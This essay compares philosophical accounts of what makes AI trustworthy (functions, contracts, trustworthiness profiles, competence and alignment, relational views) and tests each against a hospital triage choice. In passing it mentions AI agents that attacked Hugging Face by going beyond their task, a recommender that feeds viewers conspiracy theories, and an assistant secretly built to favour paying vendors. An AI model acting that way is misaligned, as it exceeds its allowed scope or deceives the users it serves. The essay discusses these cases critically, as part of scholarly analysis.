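In *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) accept that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but deny that it is trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, since it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders. He is a trustworthy gang member, although what he does is abhorrent. Moral norms may give people reason to change the recommender or stop using it, but Kelp and Simion think these norms do not affect how trustworthy it is.

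The reply is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the account attractive. The gang member deserves his boss's trust but not his victims', and the recommender may deserve the trust of advertisers but not of viewers. An account of trustworthiness should address whose trust is at stake. Also, if moral norms have no bearing on trustworthiness, justice belongs on the list only where it has helped a type of system survive. A lending system that survived because it profitably overcharged poor borrowers could then be fully trustworthy. Officials who put fairness on their lists surely meant to exclude such a system.

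Rune Nyrup raised a similar problem and, as Kelp and Simion report, proposed instead that an AI's obligations come from the norms that ought to govern the social practice it takes part in. This gives a more natural answer in the hospital case, because good medical practice plausibly includes telling families why a patient stayed on the ward. Kelp and Simion object that moral norms would then apply to far too many things, such as factory machines that have replaced human workers. But it doesn't seem absurd to say that a metal press without a safety guard falls short of the norms of decent manufacturing. The proposal's weak point is that people disagree about what the norms of a practice ought to be, including whether good triage allows a locked score.

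Another critic, Dong-yong Choi, denies that having a function is enough to create an obligation. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation they attribute is limited. A satnav ought to guide drivers only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so one that nobody installs does nothing wrong. This clarifies what the satnav ought to do, but not whether it owes anyone anything. It ought to give the right route in the same sense that a thermometer ought to show the right temperature, which the sceptics have never denied.

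Choi also argues that someone who does more than duty requires is more trustworthy than someone who does just enough. Kelp and Simion reply by comparing two nurseries that are identical except that one gives the children a sticker each week. Parents may prefer that nursery, but it is no more trustworthy than the other. If it served healthier food instead, it might be more trustworthy, but only because nurseries ought to serve healthy food anyway. This reply seems right, and by the same reasoning a charming manner may make a chatbot nicer to use without making it any more trustworthy.

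Fei Song, who defends goodwill as the basis of trust, objects that Kelp and Simion's account wrongly implies that AI can betray people. Kelp and Simion use an example from Hawley to explain why this implication may be correct. If a colleague brings extra sandwiches every day, others can predict that he will do so tomorrow, but they aren't entitled to the sandwiches. Betrayal requires an expectation about what someone ought to do, not just a prediction about what they will do. People can have such expectations of AI, because its functions determine how it ought to work. If AI can't betray anyone, Kelp and Simion would rather give up the link between trust and betrayal than tell people they are mistaken when they say they trust their cars.

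They also argue that philosophers need an account on which AI can be trustworthy, because AI is better than doctors at diagnosing some cancers and people may refuse to use it if they don't trust it. This argument is weak because the benefit of patients trusting an accurate system is no evidence about what trustworthiness is, and patients could be told how accurate the system is without such an account.

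Song proposes instead that people can trust a whole network of humans and machines, provided that the humans are trustworthy and the machines reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that such a network can still treat some groups unjustly. The hospital might have kind managers, careful doctors and a program that reliably applies what it learned from old records, and still keep the wrong patients on the ward.

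### Trust as trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, start with the person who trusts. On their account, people always trust an AI to keep some particular "contract". This can be any behaviour that people find useful, such as giving correct answers or treating people of different races equally. Nobody has to write the contract down, but anyone who discusses trust in an AI should make clear which contract they mean. The main definitions are:

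- An AI is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts an AI to keep a contract if she believes it is trustworthy to that contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. If she sees no risk, there is no trust.
- Her trust is warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. It must be possible, at least in theory, to change her trust by changing how capable the AI is of keeping the contract.

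For example, a company with a large budget may build both an accurate model and a beautiful interface. If a user trusts the model because of the interface, her trust is unwarranted even though the model is good, because she would have trusted a bad model with the same interface just as much. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust before and after making the model better or worse. Choudhury and colleagues' experiment came close to such a test. Health professionals trusted wrong advice only slightly less than correct advice, so probably only a little of their trust was warranted.

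Warranted trust is "intrinsic" if the user understands how the AI reasons and this matches her idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor cites respectable studies. It is "extrinsic" if it rests on how the AI behaves, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. The account therefore accommodates both sides of the dispute over whether trust should rest on transparency or reliability. It also explains why a layperson may not trust a simple model. If she doesn't know what good reasoning about sepsis looks like, seeing the model's reasoning won't help her decide whether to trust it.

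All four notions fit this account. The purpose of trust is to anticipate what the AI will do, so people gain predictability when their trust is warranted. Explicability, human agency and safety can each be the subject of a contract, and Jacovi and colleagues propose treating the requirements in the European guidelines this way. They matched the requirements with existing kinds of documentation and methods of explanation, but listed neither for the requirement that a system be generally safe and have a fallback plan.

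The definition of trustworthiness has a serious flaw, because it requires only that an AI be able to keep its contract, not that it be disposed to keep it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were presumably able to stay within their task, but they didn't. A definition should also require the disposition, as Simion and Kelp's does.

The account also excludes almost nothing, since a contract could cover low energy use as easily as accuracy. This is less of a problem than it would be for a list, because nobody has to call a system trustworthy overall. The hospital can say that its software is trustworthy to one contract but not to another.

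But the hospital still has to decide which contracts to insist on. Suppose it would like to promise patients three things: at most 25 mistakes per 1,000 patients, a doctor who can overrule any score, and an explanation of every score. It could keep only the first promise with the locked model, only the second with the opaque model with overrides, and only the last two with the readable rule. Setting this out would help the hospital avoid promising what it can't deliver, but it wouldn't show which promise patients have the best claim to. Patients may also never have had a chance to negotiate.

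### When is it still the same system?

In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) uses contracts for a different purpose, to determine when two AI systems are the same and when one system survives a change. Ferrario calls the set of contracts that a system must keep its "trustworthiness profile". On this account, two systems with the same technical function are the same system at a given time if and only if they have the same profile and the same level of trustworthiness.

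The level at time t, written τ(t), depends on how well the system meets its contracts. In Ferrario's simplest example, the only contract is to stay at least 90% accurate. Then τ is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is at least 70% but below 90%, and 0 if it is below 70%. Because the levels are broad, a system doesn't become a different system each time its accuracy changes slightly.

Ferrario imagines a company that sells two hospitals copies of a program for finding small fractures in X-rays. One hospital often retrains its copy on varied, carefully chosen data. The other retrains rarely, on poorer data, and checks the results less carefully. After a while the first copy is clearly better, and on Ferrario's account the hospitals no longer have the same system, even if a surgeon at the second hospital tells patients they do. So either hospital has good reason to repeat its safety checks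 after an update, even if the product's name hasn't changed.

The profile doesn't settle conflicts between contracts, because someone has to combine them into a single level, and Ferrario leaves open how. Suppose the hospital takes a weighted average of two scores, one for accuracy and one for offering explanations and overrides. The readable rule offers both and gets 1 on the second score, while the locked model offers neither and gets 0. If the accuracy score is the share of patients the hospital judges correctly, the readable rule gets 0.96 and the locked model 0.98, so the locked model wins only if accuracy has more than about 98% of the weight. If the accuracy score is instead the share of the readable rule's mistakes that a system avoids, the scores are 0 and 0.5, and the locked model wins if accuracy has more than two thirds of the weight. An apparently technical choice of scale could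 therefore decide which system the hospital calls more trustworthy, even though the facts are the same.

### Competence and alignment

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) makes the interests of the person who trusts part of the definition, whereas neither a function nor a contract has to be good for that person. The paper considers assistants that plan and act for users, for example by organising a birthday party and paying for the venue. Manzini, Keeling and their colleagues all worked for Google, which makes such assistants. They argue that users trust both the assistant and its developer, and that each must meet two conditions.

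| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Can do what it is supposed to do | Fits users' values and interests |
| Developer | Can build an assistant with the necessary abilities | Has the skill, motives and commitments to build an assistant that fits users' values and interests |

An assistant can be misaligned by accident or by design. A medical assistant trained on an online forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses may give convincing but unsafe advice. A developer may also deliberately build an assistant to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access, while its user thinks of it as a friend who books holidays to suit her.

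Users usually can't tell which kind of assistant they have, because developers know far more than users do about what it optimises for. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside regulators. They accept that such evidence reduces the need for trust, and that an AI can't truly betray anyone.

The four notions fit into this account fairly well. Safety depends on both competence and alignment. Predictability is part of knowing whether an assistant is competent for a task. Explanations can provide evidence of alignment, and human agency gives users some protection where that evidence is insufficient. Manzini and colleagues mention, as one safeguard, a regular pause in which the user reviews and authorises the assistant's plans.

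The account also handles cases that are difficult for the others. A recommender that holds viewers' attention by feeding them conspiracy theories is competent but doesn't serve their interests, so it isn't trustworthy to them. A vendor that protects patients only because it fears a fine lacks the right motives. But requiring a trustworthy assistant to have a developer with good motives seems too strong. A greedy company might build an assistant that serves its users well because the law or competition forces it to. The company's motives would matter most when it updated the assistant or when the law changed.

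In the hospital, competence favours the locked model. It is harder to tell what alignment favours, because doctors use the system but patients bear the consequences. Patients have an interest in surviving, but they may also value an explanation or a doctor who can make an exception. When beds run out, no system can serve every patient's interests. Manzini and colleagues notice a mild version of this problem, in which two people ask their assistants to agree on a restaurant but want different food. Their conditions don't determine whose wishes should win. And if "values" covers everything users care about, alignment could again include everything good.

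### One word for several things

Some writers think it is a mistake to look for a single account. Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The epistemologies of trust* that people don't agree on what "trustworthy AI" means because they have different worldviews, and that better technical work would not fix this. They call trust a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that several groups share although each understands it in its own way. They distinguish four worldviews:

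- The technocratic view treats trust as a matter of measurement.
- The relational view treats it as a matter of agency and a social contract.
- The critical view sets trust against power.
- The pragmatic view treats it as a matter of everyday checking.

These worldviews emerged from discussions among the leaders of institutes at George Washington University, so another group might have divided them differently. But all four could plausibly appear on the hospital's purchasing committee. A technocrat might count mistakes and choose the locked model. Someone with a relational view might ask how locking the scores would affect the bond between doctors and patients. A critic might ask who gains from it and who could complain. A pragmatist might ask whether the night staff have time to check a score.

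The worldviews don't match the four notions one to one. The technocrat and the critic could both demand explanations, one to find bugs and the other to expose an abuse of power. This may be why people can agree on a list of requirements but disagree about what would satisfy it. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues similarly question whether the concept of trust unites different fields, and warn that numerical indicators don't match its many meanings.

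Broniatowski and colleagues recommend a pluralistic approach that acknowledges the contradictions. This could stop the committee members from misunderstanding each other, but the hospital can still install only one system. Pluralists can fairly reply that a single definition would merely hide the choice, as the weighted average did. But they still need a way to reject bad views. For example, a committee member who thinks the locked model never makes mistakes is wrong about the facts rather than expressing a different worldview.

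### Trust as a relationship

Others keep to a single account but deny that trustworthiness belongs to the machine. According to the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), a summary of the George Washington paper, Joubin sees trust as something that develops between users and AI applications as people take part in processes and exchanges. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (2025), attribute trustworthiness to a network that includes designers, producers, regulators and the technology itself. They think people who say they trust a system are extending to it, by analogy, the trust they have in those who made it. They want new regulation to focus on AI's reliability rather than on increasing people's trust in it.

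Most research on medical AI takes a narrower view. *Between map and maze* (2026), a review of how researchers understand trust in healthcare AI, found that 66 of 82 publications ignored the social and technical system around the AI and focused on things like principles, technical distinctions or measurements. The other 16 emphasised relationships and processes. The review warns that principles and checklists, though it doesn't reject them, can hide how people negotiate trust in practice and how unevenly trust is spread.

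Unlike the other accounts, relational accounts explain why past mistreatment can give a group good reason to distrust even an accurate system. Amugongo (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, draws on African communitarian philosophies and proposes that developers involve communities throughout an AI system's life, so that trust can build gradually. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (2025), the outcome of an expert workshop, likewise describes trust as involving a moral response to patients' vulnerability.

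The relationships that matter may vary between cultures. *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) criticises the main accounts of trustworthy AI for relying too much on Western ideas. In Confucian thought, the closest term, *xìn*, is one of five constant virtues and mainly concerns what a person says she will do. It requires judging the situation as well as keeping promises. Someone who understands trust this way would find it odd to apply the word to software, and especially to call a locked model trustworthy because nobody can make it depart from its scores.

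A relational account helps the hospital more with how to choose than with what to choose. Patients and staff should take part in the decision, learn how the system performs, and be able to reopen the question later. If they knowingly chose the locked model, the choice would respect their agency even though the model removes the doctors' power to decide. But participation doesn't guarantee a fair result. A majority might accept a system that put most of the risk on a few patients, even if those patients took part in every meeting and voted against it.

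### What the accounts imply for the hospital

| Account | What it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Function-based obligations (Simion and Kelp) | Choose the locked model, unless explanations or overrides help to explain why hospitals kept such systems | Whose trust matters, and what to do if a system's function is bad for patients |
| Contracts (Jacovi and colleagues) | State which promises each system can keep | Which promises to make when no system can keep them all |
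| Trustworthiness profiles (Ferrario) | Check after each update that it is still the system the hospital approved | How to combine several contracts into one level |
| Competence and alignment (Manzini and colleagues) | Reject a system that works against patients, and look into the vendor's motives | Whose interests come first when they conflict |
| Four worldviews (Broniatowski and colleagues) | Find out what each member of the committee means by trust | Which view should prevail |
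| Relational accounts | Let patients and staff share in the choice and reopen it later | What to do if they disagree or treat a minority unfairly |

Only the function-based account comes close to identifying which system to trust, and its answer depends on what triage systems are for. If their function is to get the sickest patients into intensive care, accuracy matters most. If it is to help doctors decide who needs intensive care, a model that doctors have to obey doesn't perform that function. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the disagreement about priorities becomes a disagreement about the system's function.

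The accounts are partly compatible. The hospital could use contracts to state what it expects, ask about the vendor's motives as Manzini and colleagues suggest, and let patients help write the contracts. This would give each of the four notions a role, but the hospital would still need a rule for conflicts between them.

*Beyond the algorithm* proposes a method based on "lexical thresholds". A lexical ranking works like a dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. With a threshold, the most important value takes priority only until a system has enough of it. Under a simple rule of this kind, the hospital might first exclude any system that makes too many mistakes, then prefer systems that doctors can overrule, and finally those that staff can explain.

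| Most mistakes allowed per 1,000 patients | Systems that pass | System the rule selects |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | All three | Readable rule |
| 35 | Opaque model with overrides, locked model | Opaque model with overrides |
| 25 | Locked model | Locked model |

Unlike most of the accounts, this rule selects a system, if at least one makes few enough mistakes to pass. It also doesn't give up every explanation for a tiny gain in accuracy, whereas a hospital that simply minimised mistakes would. But changing the limit from 45 to 25 changes the result, and none of the accounts supplies the number. Two people who agree about what trust is will set different limits if one would accept ten extra mistakes per 1,000 patients to keep a doctor's judgement and the other would accept none.
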